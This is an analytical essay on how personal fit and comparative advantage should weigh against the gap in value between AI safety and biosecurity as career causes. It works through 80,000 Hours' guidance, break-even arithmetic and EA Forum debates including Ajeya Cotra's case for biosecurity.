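# Personal fit and comparative advantage in choosing between existential risk causes

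## The claim that fit can outweigh the choice of cause

People who want to spend their careers lowering the chance of a global catastrophe have to decide which catastrophe to work on. Suppose a microbiologist has two job offers. One is a junior post at an institute that studies how to keep advanced AI systems under human control. The other is a post designing early-warning systems for engineered pandemics, which is close to her doctoral work and in a field where she is already known. She thinks AI is the greater danger, but she expects to be a middling AI researcher and a very good pandemic researcher.

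Some careers advisers would tell her that biosecurity may well be the better choice. They claim that a person can do more good on a lower-ranked problem than on the top-ranked one if they are sufficiently better at the work. The claim is hard to deny when stated this loosely, since few people would advise a brilliant epidemiologist to become a bad programmer. The open questions are how much better a person needs to be, and whether many people or only a handful are that much better.

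### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. A cause is a problem that someone could devote a career to, such as AI safety, biosecurity or nuclear security. All three are at least partly about existential risk.

The cause gap, G, is the good done by one more average worker in AI safety divided by the good done by one more average worker in the other cause. If the other cause is biosecurity and G is 5, five more average workers in biosecurity would do as much good as one more in AI safety. G depends on more than how dangerous each risk is, because another worker may add little if plenty of people already work on a risk, even a terrible one. Since G is defined for an average worker, it leaves out everything particular to the person choosing.

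The EA Forum is the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Its reference page *Personal fit* first defines personal fit loosely, as a person's chances of excelling in a job, and then formally, as their productivity in the job divided by the average productivity of the others likely to take it. Productivity here means long-run productivity, so two slow years spent learning the field don't by themselves make a career changer a bad fit.

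Fit also depends on the comparison group. Nearly everyone who applies for the microbiologist's kind of biosecurity job is good at biology, so her doctorate may only make her typical among them. Her reputation in the field is a better reason to expect a high fit. Both are part of her career capital, meaning the skills, contacts, credentials and reputation that make a person more effective in later jobs.

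Relative fit is a person's fit in the other cause divided by their fit in AI safety. If the microbiologist would be three times as productive as the average person in biosecurity and three-quarters as productive as the average in AI safety, her relative fit is 3 ÷ 0.75, or 4. Someone who would be below average in both causes can also have a relative fit of 4, for example with a fit of 0.8 in biosecurity and 0.2 in AI safety.

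A person's comparative advantage is the job in which they add most to a group's total good once the others' choices adjust to theirs. This can differ from the job they are best at. In an invented example, Ana and Ben are the only candidates for two vacancies, one in biosecurity and one in AI safety. For simplicity, an average worker would do equal good in either.

| Illustrative fit | Biosecurity | AI safety |
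|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Ben | 1.8 | 0.5 |

Ana is better at biosecurity than Ben, and better at it than she is at AI safety, so if she chose alone, she would take the biosecurity job. Ben would then fill the AI safety vacancy, and together they would do the work of 2.0 + 0.5 = 2.5 average people. If they swap, the total is 1.5 + 1.8 = 3.3. Ana's comparative advantage is therefore in AI safety, because Ben is nearly as good as she is at biosecurity but much worse at AI safety. The EA Forum page likewise treats personal fit as a measure of absolute advantage, and notes that when people can coordinate, taking a job with lower personal fit may do more for the community as a whole.

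### What 80,000 Hours advises

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, holds that the choice of cause usually matters most but that fit can outweigh it. It says on its home page that the problem people work on is "probably the largest factor" in how big a difference they can make. It ranks power-seeking AI systems first among the world's most pressing problems and engineered pandemics third, and it urges anyone who wants a high-impact career to consider working on AI. It adds that a person's focus will also depend on their opportunities to contribute to each issue.

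80,000 Hours explains the reasoning behind "largest factor" in an older article, *Why the problem you work on is the biggest driver*. It argues that some problems are over 100 times bigger than others, and some are over 100 times more neglected, meaning that fewer people and less money already go to them. Multiplied together, those differences would make work on some problems 10,000 times as valuable as work on others. 80,000 Hours thinks there are good reasons not to take that figure at face value and suggests acting as if the difference were nearer 1,000 times. It roughly estimates that moving from a typical social issue in a rich country to global poverty might multiply a person's impact by 10 to 100, and that moving from global poverty to existential risk might do the same again.

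Neither of those steps moves from one existential risk to another. Nor does the comparison in 80,000 Hours' *Which global problems do you think are most pressing?*, where one person working on a top issue, such as a pandemic worse than COVID-19, is worth over 100 working on a more typical one, such as education in the developed world or animal shelters. Both of the microbiologist's offers are to work on top issues. So the choice of problem could well be the biggest influence on impact across all careers, but knowing that would do rather little to help her choose between AI and biosecurity.

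In the older article, 80,000 Hours also rejects the idea that everyone should work on AI, which it describes as a common misreading of its views. It says a career's impact depends on how pressing the problem is, how large a contribution the path allows, and personal fit. It thinks the problem is often the most important of these, but not so important that people who accept its ranking should work only on the top problem. It often encourages people with biology backgrounds to work on pandemics instead of AI, because they fit that work better. It once attached a similar caveat to its ranking of career paths, saying that the best openings in a lower-ranked path will often be better than most openings in a higher-ranked one (quoted in the EA Forum post *I wonder whether 80,000 Hours should be more transparent*).

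However, people who come to 80,000 Hours for advice are often tempted by an issue they regard as second-tier, because it looks easier to enter. The organisation replies that if the top-tier issue might offer ten times the impact, it is often worth spending some time finding out whether they could do the work. This applies to the microbiologist, who has not yet tried AI research and is only guessing that her prospects there are poor.

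### The senior development policy case

One example from 80,000 Hours is a person it advised who had to choose between taking a senior position in international development policy and starting at the bottom in emerging technology policy. The advisers thought this person could contribute about 100 times as much in the senior position, and that it was also the better personal fit. They recommended international development over AI.

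This was a real recommendation against the top-ranked cause, which makes it good evidence that 80,000 Hours means its caveat. It is weaker evidence about the microbiologist. International development is not an existential risk cause, so the case is not a choice between two existential risks. It is a choice across the wider gap that 80,000 Hours puts very roughly at 10 to 100. Dividing a hundredfold contribution by a gap of that size leaves the senior post somewhere between level with the junior one and ten times better. (The division is only illustrative. 80,000 Hours does not make it, and its range was for broad categories of problem, not for these two jobs.)

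The figure of 100 also does not measure fit. Anyone in a senior policy post has far more influence than a new recruit, and 80,000 Hours mentions personal fit separately, as a further reason. Relative fit compares a person with the others likely to take each job. If an equally able candidate was next in line for the senior post, most of that hundredfold influence would have existed without the person 80,000 Hours advised. The comparison is also between an advanced career and one just starting, and the recruit in technology policy might hold a senior post too in fifteen years. 80,000 Hours presents the number as an impression, without a calculation behind it. The case does show that seniority earned in one field can be very valuable, and that somebody who changes field gives up much of it.

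### The turn towards AI in 2025 and 2026

80,000 Hours has ranked risks from AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but for years it spread its effort over many causes. In 2025 it announced in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that it would put its proactive effort into helping people work on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. It thought that AGI might plausibly arrive by 2030 and that laws and norms for it could still be influenced. After January 2026 it changed the date on the page to "within the next decade", because it had come to think AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030.

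80,000 Hours left room for fit in one sentence, in a list of things for readers to consider before making the same shift in their own careers. Under "personal situation and fit", it wrote that most of the very best ways to have an impact now came from helping AGI go well, but that it still did not think everyone trying to maximise their impact should be working on AI. Its advice to individuals therefore stayed conditional, although its ranking of causes had become more emphatic.

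The shift affected people who fit best in other causes. 80,000 Hours said it would do little or no further research into careers outside AI-related causes, and acknowledged that this would leave those areas more neglected. It would still advise on biosecurity where it overlaps with AI, and suggested that someone else might found an organisation to advise on biosecurity or nuclear security careers without that overlap.

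80,000 Hours put the new edition of its career guide online in May 2026, and it still emphasises the choice of problem. In the introduction, *Why read this guide?*, 80,000 Hours recalls finding that some problems had stakes hundreds of times larger than others and received hundreds of times less attention. It concluded that the choice of problem could matter even more than exactly how a person tackles it. In *The world's biggest problems*, from the previous edition, it said that choosing the right problem could raise a person's impact over 100 times. The new introduction describes the organisation as "mostly focused on AI". It neither repeats nor withdraws the denial that everyone should work on AI, but its examples are readers who work in different causes: one secured funding for masks against the next pandemic, one helped found a field that studies how AI systems work on the inside, and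 one started a fish welfare charity.

80,000 Hours gives individuals plainer advice elsewhere on its website. In *Top career paths*, it tells readers to start with a broad list of high-impact options, including pandemic prevention and biosecurity, and then choose by personal fit. On that advice, the microbiologist could take the biosecurity job.

The organisation's May 2026 strategy complicates her choice in a different way. 80,000 Hours (2026) calls the existential-scale issues that stem from advanced AI the most pressing "by a considerable margin". The issues it names include AI-enabled biological risks, alongside misaligned AI and extreme concentration of power, so an early-warning system that would catch a pathogen designed with an AI system's help might well count as work on the top-ranked group. "Considerable" also doesn't specify the size of the margin, which separates AI-related issues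 from everything else, not AI safety from biosecurity.

Two months later, 80,000 Hours narrowed its job board. In *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), the board's manager wrote that AI had advanced faster than they had expected and that this was becoming an "all-hands-on-deck situation". The board stopped listing mid-career and senior roles in global health, animal welfare and climate change, but kept junior roles in those fields for the career capital they offer. It made no change to biosecurity or nuclear security. The manager thought biosecurity looked robustly good even apart from its connection with AI. The person who once weighed a senior development post against a junior technology one would get less encouragement from the board today, at least if the senior post were in global health, while the microbiologist would still find both of her jobs listed.

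The manager also takes up the objection that fit matters and that some people's best opportunities lie outside AI. The manager concedes that any minimum standard for listing jobs will exclude some people's best option, and that this is a real drawback, but argues that a person's fit for a type of role usually does not depend on the cause, since every cause needs operations staff, strategists and communicators. If that is right, relative fit will be close to 1 for a great many people, and even a modest gap between causes will decide which one they should choose. The argument is less persuasive for a microbiologist, whose years of training are mostly specific to microbiology.

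The opposing view, which goes further than 80,000 Hours does, is that nearly all longtermists (people who give great moral weight to the prospects of future generations) should work on AI. Simon Skade has defended a view of this kind, and his argument depends on how far a person's fit for one cause carries over to another.

Both camps accept that fit and cause both matter, and biosecurity is the better choice for the microbiologist only if her relative fit exceeds the cause gap. To choose between the camps, she would need to know how large the gap is between AI safety and biosecurity in particular, since the hundredfold figures compare existential risks with something else. She would also need to know how large relative fit can be when it includes only the difference she herself makes, not the seniority of the post.

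## The break-even rule

80,000 Hours has a simple formula for weighing fit against everything else. In an article on personal fit that it stopped updating in 2023, 80,000 Hours tells readers to treat fit as a multiplier:

total impact = average impact of the option × personal fit

Someone with a fit of 2 does twice as much good as an average person would in the same job, and someone with a fit of 0.5 does half as much. *How to find the right career for you*, in 80,000 Hours' current career guide, keeps this idea. It begins with a checklist for the perfect job that adds fit to career capital, immediate impact and supportive conditions, then corrects the sum because fit multiplies average impact.

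Personal fit multiplies the good that an average worker does in a cause, so doubling one's fit is worth five times as much in a cause where the average worker does five times as much good. If fit were added instead, being good at a job would be worth the same in every cause. Someone who would be equally good at everything would therefore do the most good in the top-ranked cause.

### Deriving the rule

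Call the good done by one more average worker in biosecurity 1 unit. One more average worker in AI safety then does G units, by the definition of the cause gap. The formula gives a particular person's impact in each:

impact in biosecurity = 1 × fit in biosecurity

impact in AI safety = G × fit in AI safety

Biosecurity is the better choice when the top line is larger than the bottom one, that is, when fit in biosecurity > G × fit in AI safety. Dividing both sides by fit in AI safety gives:

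fit in biosecurity ÷ fit in AI safety > G

The left-hand side is relative fit, so a person would do more good in the other cause when their relative fit exceeds G. Their break-even point, the cause gap at which they would do equal good in either cause, is therefore equal to their relative fit. The microbiologist had a fit of 3 in biosecurity and 0.75 in AI safety, so her break-even point is 3 / 0.75 = 4.

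| Illustrative cause gap | Her impact in biosecurity | Her impact in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 3 | 7.5 |

The rule holds only if "average impact" means what one more average worker would add. That can be much less than the average impact of the people already working on the cause, because they will have taken the best opportunities first.

The two jobs also have to be typical of their causes. 80,000 Hours' *Why some of your career options probably have 100x the impact* multiplies problem, path and fit. Someone who finds a problem where extra resources go three times as far, and a path where they can contribute three times as much, has nine times the impact. If the microbiologist's biosecurity post had three times the influence of a typical one and her AI post were typical, she would have to compare G with 4 × 3 = 12. The extra factor of 3 comes from the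 post, as does most of the hundredfold advantage in the senior development policy case.

80,000 Hours thinks people can often find an option ten times better on each factor, which would make it 1,000 times better overall. But it concedes that an option is often not better on every factor at once, and that people who switch problems may become less sure of their fit. The break-even rule is for weighing this trade-off.

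### Average in one option, top 30% in the other

80,000 Hours illustrates the formula with a person who expects to be average in option A and in the top 30% in option B. If the top 30% produce twice as much as the average, this person has a fit of 1 in A and 2 in B, and B could be better even if A does up to twice as much good on average. Suppose A is AI safety and B is biosecurity. If AI safety does 1.5 times as much good on average, biosecurity is the better choice for this person, by 2 to 1.5. If it does 3 times as much, AI safety is better, by 3 to 2.

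The example assumes that the person ends up in the top 30%. If that group produces twice the average, it accounts for 60% of all output, and the other 70% produce about 0.57 times the average each. Someone with an even chance of landing in either group would have an expected fit of about 1.3, so their break-even point would fall from 2 to 1.3. (This calculation is illustrative and isn't in the article.) 80,000 Hours adds that people in the top 30% are harder to replace, which would raise the break-even point by an amount that depends on the next-best candidate.

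### The scoring system

With a break-even point of 2, personal fit would decide only between causes that are nearly equal. 80,000 Hours allowed for far larger differences between problems in a scoring system it wrote mostly in 2017 and revised slightly in 2019. The system scored each problem on scale (how much solving it would improve the world), neglectedness, and solvability (the fraction of it that doubling the effort would solve).

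The scores are logarithmic, like the Richter scale, and two extra points mean a factor of 10. Adding logarithms multiplies the underlying quantities, so a user can total each problem's scores, and the difference between the totals gives the ratio between the problems.

| Difference in score | Times as effective |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 3 |
| 2 | 10 |
| 3 | about 32 |
| 4 | 100 |

Users could then add a score for their own fit. A motivated person who could become a world leader in the field scored 4. A reasonable fit, with some relevant skills and a fair amount of motivation, scored 2. Someone with no relevant skills, or who could not be motivated to do the work, scored 0. Fit can therefore change how causes compare by a factor of up to 100. The difference between a reasonable fit and an exceptional one is a factor of 10.

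If those scores are right, nobody should choose biosecurity on grounds of fit once G exceeds 100. When G is between 10 and 100, only people who would be worse than a reasonable fit for AI safety and better than a reasonable fit for biosecurity should do so. When G is below 10, a potential world leader in biosecurity should stay there even if she would make a reasonable AI researcher.

80,000 Hours was reasonably confident that one problem was more effective to work on than another when their total scores differed by 4 points or more. It said that 3 points or fewer looked "more like a close call". It was cautious because each score is imprecise, and adding them compounds the errors. Three points is a factor of about 32, and a real gap that large would outweigh fit for nearly everybody.

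Suppose AI safety leads by 3 points, and the potential world leader in biosecurity makes up 2 of them through fit. Taken literally, the scores still favor switching to AI safety, which remains 1 point ahead, or about three times better. However, an error of slightly more than 1 point anywhere in the sum would reverse the answer. A 3-point lead is therefore too small to settle the choice for someone like her, though it is easily large enough for someone who fits both causes about equally well.

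The fit scores are a judgement 80,000 Hours made in about 2017. It wrote a short description for each of three levels and spaced them a factor of 10 apart, without measuring anyone's output. It did say that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median, but fit is relative to the average. In a field where a few people account for a large share of the total impact, the average can be well above the median, so a top performer's fit will be smaller than those multiples imply. 80,000 Hours also expected fit to matter a lot for researchers and entrepreneurs and less for donors, but the three levels are the same for everyone.

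### Bringing in the size of the risks

The break-even rule takes G as given. Two models posted on the EA Forum start a step earlier, with the probability of each catastrophe, and use it to estimate which risk a person should work on.

One analysis considers only AI and biological risks, because it assumes these are significantly larger than any others. It uses R for the probability that a risk causes human extinction before 2100, and T for an individual's "tractability", roughly how much that person could reduce the risk by specialising in it for some number of years. It compares these quantities in bands: greater (by less than 10 times), much greater (about 100 times) and much, much greater (1,000 times or more).

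If R is only somewhat greater for AI, the author thinks people should spread out across both risks, and that anyone with a higher T for biosecurity should probably work on that. The author recalls that the philosopher Toby Ord put the ratio of the two risks at about 3, which would fall in this range. If R is about 100 times greater for AI, a person should work on AI unless their T for AI is close to zero or their T for biosecurity is around 1,000 times higher. The author thinks a few such people may exist, but probably not many who are early in their careers.

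The author then applies these terms to a forum dispute. *Longtermists should work on AI* argued, with more than 75% confidence, that longtermists who want to prioritise impact should strongly consider working on AI or on improving how it develops. It included most longtermists with a biology background, because AI work needs a wide range of skills. In the most upvoted reply, a commenter accepted that AI was the larger risk but argued that someone very well suited to nuclear security could still reduce existential risk more by working on that. The two sides disagreed much more about T than about R.

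The definition of T is unclear. The author suggests that it could be the expected reduction in the probability of extinction. If so, T already reflects the size of the risk, and a person should choose the cause with the higher T and ignore R. R matters separately only if T is the share of a risk that a person would remove. Impact is then R × T, and with AI risk three times as large as biological risk, a person would have more impact in biosecurity only if they would remove more than three times as large a share of biological risk as of AI risk.

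As the author notices, T also mixes features of the person with features of the problem. The cause gap, G, should include the ratio of the risks and how tractable each problem is for anybody, while relative fit should include only what the individual adds. A risk three times as large therefore doesn't imply a cause gap of 3.

### When something else may kill everyone anyway

*A model about the effect of total existential risk on career choice*, by a forum user called Jonas, asks how the risks interact. Jonas assumes that each risk has its own independent probability p of ending the world, that a person who devotes a whole career to one risk lowers its probability by some amount d, and that all anyone cares about is whether the world survives. With only two risks, the world survives with this probability:

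(1 − p for AI) × (1 − p for biology)

An AI career adds d to the first bracket, so it raises the chance of survival by d for AI × (1 − p for biology). A biosecurity career raises it by d for biology × (1 − p for AI). Biosecurity is therefore better when:

d for biology ÷ d for AI > (1 − p for biology) ÷ (1 − p for AI)

With any number of risks, the best career is the one with the highest d ÷ (1 − p), where d is the number of percentage points the person would take off a risk and p is the probability of that risk. Jonas's illustrative probabilities are 90% for AI, 10% for biological risk and 1% for asteroids. On those figures, a person would have to take nine times as many percentage points off the biological risk as off the AI risk to do equal good, because people saved from a fatal pandemic would still have a 90% chance of being killed by AI.

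Jonas shows that when the probabilities are uncertain, the result still holds using expected values, as long as the uncertainties about different risks are independent. A commenter doubted that they are, because some uncertainties, such as whether humanity could recover after civilisation collapsed, affect several risks at once. Jonas replied that our uncertainties about AI and pandemics are probably unrelated. That seems hasty if AI systems can help people design pathogens, since progress against one risk would then change the other.

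*People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) reaches the same rule for dividing a budget between independent risks, assuming that spending reduces each risk in proportion and can't eliminate any of them. The rule gives priority to the risk with the lowest ratio of survival chance to "addressability", meaning how much the budget would improve that chance. In the paper's example, humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because the chance of surviving both is then 3.6% (9% × 40%) rather than 3.2% (4% × 80%).

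They also tested whether people see this. In their first experiment, 783 participants divided an imaginary $100 million among three risks to minimise the chance that any of the disasters occurred. Participants sensibly put more money into risks that money could reduce more, but they spread it too evenly and gave too little to the risks humanity was least likely to survive. A person choosing a career could easily make the same mistake by asking how much they would reduce each risk on its own.

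It is a serious mistake only if at least one of the risks is high. Elga calculated in a forum discussion of the paper that if humanity has a 90% chance of surviving one risk and 99% of surviving another, a small reduction in the larger risk is worth 10% more than an equal reduction in the smaller. If the 90% were 80%, it would be worth about 24% more. A commenter who thought near-term extinction very unlikely said the difference is modest for risks below 10%, and Elga agreed.

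The two forum models are compatible once we know what an average worker achieves. In the illustrative table below, AI risk is always nine times biological risk, and only the total risk changes.

| AI risk | Biological risk | G if average workers remove equal percentage points | G if average workers remove equal shares of each risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1% | 1.1 | 9.8 |
| 45% | 5% | 1.7 | 15.5 |
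| 90% | 10% | 9 | 81 |

The microbiologist, whose break-even point is 4, should choose biosecurity in only two of these six cases, those where workers remove equal percentage points and the AI risk is 9% or 45%. For anyone who puts the AI risk below about 50%, whether a worker removes percentage points or shares matters much more than how high the total risk is. Someone who puts the AI risk at 90% gets a large cause gap either way.

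### Where multiplication fails

The formula works reasonably well when fit is near zero. A tiny fit multiplied by a large average is still small, and 80,000 Hours says it would never recommend a high-impact job that a person would be bad at. Relative fit works less well because it involves dividing by the tiny number. Someone who would be average in biosecurity has a relative fit of 20 if their fit in AI safety is 0.05, and 50 if it is 0.02, and nobody can tell those two apart in advance. Such a person can conclude only that they shouldn't take that particular AI job. They might still be good at another one, such as a job in policy or operations, so the rule should use their fit in the best job they could get in each cause.

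The derivation also assumes that the average worker does more good than harm in expectation. Suppose an AI safety project has a 70% chance of doing 1 unit of good and a 30% chance of doing 3 units of harm, perhaps by helping companies build dangerous systems sooner. Its expected value is −0.2, and someone twice as productive would make it worse, at −0.4. Fit is a ratio of productivities, so it also doesn't measure judgement. A very productive biologist who publishes the details of a dangerous pathogen could do more harm than a mediocre one who publishes nothing.

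Jobs with a minimum standard cause a different problem, because a person below the standard contributes nothing. 80,000 Hours finds that once people have narrowed their options to jobs that might tackle pressing problems, one of the most important questions is often whether they would get the job. The microbiologist already has both offers, but suppose she had only the biosecurity offer and a 20% chance of getting the AI post. With a cause gap of 5, her impact would be 3.75 in the AI post and 3 in biosecurity. If the biosecurity institute will wait, she should apply for the AI post, since her expected impact is 0.2 × 3.75 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.15. If she has to turn the institute down first and has nothing else to fall back on, her expected impact from applying is only 0.75, so she should take the biosecurity job.

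Some work is useful only if it meets a minimum standard. The formula implies that two people with a fit of 0.5 achieve as much as one average person. That may be about right for screening samples, but it is wrong for a mathematical proof, because two flawed attempts don't add up to a sound one. In such work, someone just below the standard has an effective fit of zero, though a few months of training might be enough to bring them up to it.

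## How large the gap between AI safety and other existential risks is

Using the break-even rule requires a value for G. The ratio of the two risks is only a starting point for estimating G, which also depends on how tractable each problem is and how much effort is already going into each.

### From a ratio of risks to a cause gap

80,000 Hours thinks the returns to extra work on a problem diminish roughly logarithmically. On that view, each doubling of a field removes about the same share of the risk, so growing from 100 people to 200 achieves about as much as growing from 1,000 to 2,000.

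Suppose that doubling a field would remove a tenth of the risk it works on. In a field of 100, one more person removes about 0.14% of the risk. In a field of 1,000, one more person removes about 0.014%. (These figures are illustrative.) In general, the good done by one more worker is proportional to:

size of the risk × tractability ÷ resources already committed

Tractability here means the share of the risk that a doubling of resources would remove, which 80,000 Hours called solvability in its old scoring system. Dividing the expression for AI safety by the one for the other cause gives the cause gap:

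G = (ratio of risks × ratio of tractability) ÷ ratio of resources

AI safety is the numerator in each ratio. A risk ten times as large gives a cause gap of 10 only if the two problems are equally tractable and have equal resources.

Logarithmic returns are a rule of thumb. They can't hold in an empty field, where the formula would make the first worker infinitely valuable, and they leave out whatever a tiny field gains by reaching a workable size. The formula also treats people and money as a single resource, although a field can have plenty of one and be short of the other.

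80,000 Hours no longer publishes numbers for this formula, so anyone who wants a value for G has to assemble one. Arden, its website director, explained in a forum discussion that the organisation's numerical estimates had not really been driving its views and had suggested a misleading precision. The organisation now bases its rankings on surveys of staff and outside advisers, internal discussion and Arden's own final judgement.

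### Cotra's case for biosecurity

Ajeya Cotra (2025) bet in *Ajeya's Quick takes*, posted on the EA Forum on 2 October, that a number of generalists should probably move from AI safety and policy to biosecurity. She was referring to effective altruists who are good at operations, conceptual research, writing and getting things done. Cotra worked at the time for the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving.

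She put existential risk from AI at about 20–30% and from biology at about 1–3%, which makes the AI risk about 7 to 30 times as large. She still favoured biosecurity for these people because she thought it was much more neglected and had plenty of straightforward work that could substantially reduce the problem.

Cotra didn't calculate a cause gap or say how much more neglected biosecurity was. If AI safety had ten times the resources and the two problems were equally tractable, G would be between about 0.7 and 3. (Jonas's model of interacting risks would raise both figures by about 30%, a small correction beside the others below.)

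A generalist's relative fit should be close to 1, so moving to biosecurity does more good only if G is below 1. The midpoints of Cotra's estimates, 25% and 2%, and the same tenfold difference in resources give a G of 1.25. Her advice would then be right only if biosecurity were at least a quarter more tractable than AI safety. She believes it is more tractable, since she thinks straightforward work is much harder to find in AI, especially outside technical research. If biosecurity were twice as tractable, G would fall to between about 0.3 and 1.5, and most of that range would support her advice.

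She thought the move would especially suit people unhappy with how hard it is to tell whether AI work does any good, people with a background in engineering or the hard sciences, and people who like technical problems with quick feedback but don't fit machine learning research. A biology degree was less necessary than they might assume. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team wanted help with organisations working on pathogen detection, stockpiles of protective equipment and sterilisation technology.

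Cotra said that biosecurity was not her field, that she had not thought deeply about the question, and that she was partly deferring to others about the size of the risk. She later said she had largely taken the biological figures from Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads that biosecurity team and was the colleague she suggested readers apply to work with. He knows the subject well but has a professional interest in recruiting for it, so an independent estimate would be better evidence.

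Others have given similar advice. Julian Hazell, in *julianhazell's quick takes*, endorsed it for generalists looking for their next job, though he said he hadn't thought about it a great deal either. *AIxBio looks pretty bad* reports that leading people in biosecurity have a clear plan and available funding but lack entrepreneurial people to carry out large projects. It recommends biosecurity to the next three to five such people who are undecided. In *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity*, sharmaayushmaan (2026) also said the field's main constraint is a lack of people.

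These people have plenty to do. *10 big projects for reducing bio x-risk* lists, among others, protective equipment stockpiles, do-it-yourself cleanrooms, larger food reserves and policy on dangerous synthetic organisms. This is decent evidence that biosecurity has room for a few more capable organisers, but weaker evidence about G, because a recommendation for the next five people may not hold for the next five hundred.

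### How large the two fields are

The result of this calculation depends mostly on the assumed tenfold difference in resources. 80,000 Hours and Cotra disagree even about which field is larger. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* describes biosecurity as the larger and better-established field and treats the relative neglect of AI safety as a reason to work on AI, while Cotra treats the neglect of biosecurity as a reason to leave AI. Both can be right, because "biosecurity" can mean all work that helps against outbreaks or only work aimed at the very worst ones.

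The resources going to AI safety are easier to count than those going to other existential risks. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a chapter of its new career guide, estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment (making AI systems act as intended) and control (safeguards in case they don't). It cites a 2025 count of about 600 technical and 500 non-technical staff at organisations known for AI safety, which misses many academics who do similar work elsewhere. Its rough upper estimate of spending is $1 billion a year.

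A headcount for biosecurity would depend heavily on how many public health workers it included, and spending is just as hard to classify. The world spent around $130 billion on preventing and mitigating disease outbreaks in 2024, according to 80,000 Hours, but most of that would not help against a new engineered pathogen. Some of it pays for vaccines against known diseases, and some for defences against anthrax, which doesn't spread from person to person.

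Greg Lewis, a biosecurity expert, has tried to weight the spending by how much it helps against the worst pandemics. The new guide from 80,000 Hours gives his estimate as $1–10 billion a year, while the group's article on pandemics gives an earlier estimate of about $1 billion. The group thinks the work most effective against the worst pandemics probably receives under $100 million.

The table applies the formula to each of these figures, using Cotra's risk estimates, equal tractability and $1 billion for AI safety. The values of G are illustrative calculations, not estimates by 80,000 Hours or Cotra.

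| What counts as biosecurity | Yearly spending | AI safety's resources relative to biosecurity's | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted spending, high estimate | $10 billion | 0.1 | 67 to 300 |
| Weighted spending, low estimate | $1 billion | 1 | 7 to 30 |
| Work best aimed at the worst pandemics | $100 million | 10 | 0.7 to 3 |

The microbiologist's break-even point is 4, so she should take the biosecurity job if the bottom row is right and the AI job if either of the other rows is. The tenfold assumption is defensible only under a narrow definition of biosecurity.

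The three rows can't all be right, partly because tractability has to change with the definition. Tractability here is how much of the risk would be removed by doubling the amount counted, and another $100 million would surely remove less than another $10 billion. The table uses the same tractability in every row, so it exaggerates how much the definition matters.

The narrow definition fits the microbiologist's job, and the jobs Cotra recommends, better than the broad ones. Someone who designs early-warning systems for unknown pathogens joins a small group, and the billions spent on familiar diseases have not used up the best opportunities in that work. However, the bottom row counts only well-targeted spending for biosecurity but all $1 billion for AI safety, some of which presumably also goes to work that does little about the worst outcomes. If only a third of that money were as well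 targeted as the best biosecurity work, AI safety would have about 3.3 times the resources of biosecurity, and G would be about 2 to 9. If biosecurity were also twice as tractable, G would be about 1 to 4.5.

Given Cotra's risk estimates, a G of roughly 1 to 10 seems reasonable for AI safety compared with well-targeted biosecurity work. The microbiologist's 4 falls inside that range, so the uncertainty in G is large enough to change her decision.

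Her answer would have been clearer a few years ago. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, an older profile of the problem, reported about 300 people working directly on the risk and about $50 million of spending in 2020. With $50 million for AI safety and the same three figures for biosecurity, every value of G in the table would be 20 times higher, and even the bottom row would run from 13 to 60. The old and new totals don't measure exactly the same thing, and $1 billion is an upper estimate, so the real change is probably less than 20-fold. Still, advice to put AI first regardless of fit was easier to justify when few people worked on AI safety.

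Problems within AI safety also differ widely from the average. Around 1,000 people work on alignment and control, but 80,000 Hours thinks only tens of people focus directly on preventing someone from using AI to concentrate power. If those two problems were equally large and tractable, and the second had 50 people, one more person there would do about 20 times as much good as one more in alignment and control. Someone with an offer to work on preventing concentration of power should therefore use a higher G than someone with an offer in alignment.

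### What the replies change

The replies to Cotra's post mostly dispute the ratio of the risks. Eli Lifland, an AI forecaster, asked whether the 1–3% for biology included catastrophes that AI helps to cause, and whether it allowed for how soon superintelligent AI might arrive. Cotra replied that Snyder-Beattie expected superintelligence about as soon as she did and that his figures took this into account. She guessed that the 1–3% included people using AI to make worse pathogens but excluded a misaligned AI using a bioweapon to seize power.

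Defences against pathogens would help there too, so she thought the comparison was somewhat biased towards AI, though not hugely, because bioweapons are only one way for an AI to take over. The bias could be larger than that suggests. If a tenth of a 25% risk from AI depends on bioweapons, biosecurity bears on another 2.5 percentage points of risk on top of the original 2%, and the ratio of the risks falls from 12.5 to about 5.6. This is the largest adjustment these assumptions allow, since an AI that couldn't use a pathogen might find another way to take over.

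Lifland also argued that percentages of existential risk leave out much of what is at stake with AI. People who work on it might also make a good future better, prevent extreme suffering or stop a small group from using AI to seize power. He saw a general case for working on whatever will most shape the future. If these benefits were worth as much as removing the existential risk from AI, and were just as tractable, G would double.

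Cotra accepted that the wider stakes Lifland described were a much stronger reason to work on AI, for people who find them compelling and fit the work. But she said the vast majority of generalists in AI were working on takeover and more mundane misuse, which she thought was fair to compare with biosecurity. Her answer is a good one for somebody choosing between typical jobs, but it wouldn't apply to someone whose AI job was about those wider stakes.

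The philosopher David Thorstad said there was not very much evidence for existential risk from biological causes, and that when he could get people to describe their worries, those worries were not very plausible. If he is right, G could be far higher. With a biological risk of 0.1% instead of 1–3%, the ratio of AI risk to biological risk would be 200 to 300. Even if AI safety had ten times the resources, G would be 20 to 30.

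Snyder-Beattie answered with the example of mirror life, which he would consider an existential risk if the world were unprepared. The molecules of living things have a handedness, and mirror bacteria would be made from the reversed versions. 80,000 Hours recounts that in December 2024, 38 scientists warned that such bacteria might evade immune defences, infect people, animals and plants, and have few natural predators. Nobody can make them yet, though it might become possible in less than a decade. The example answers the objection that nobody can describe a plausible threat, but it doesn't show that the probability is as high as 1–3%.

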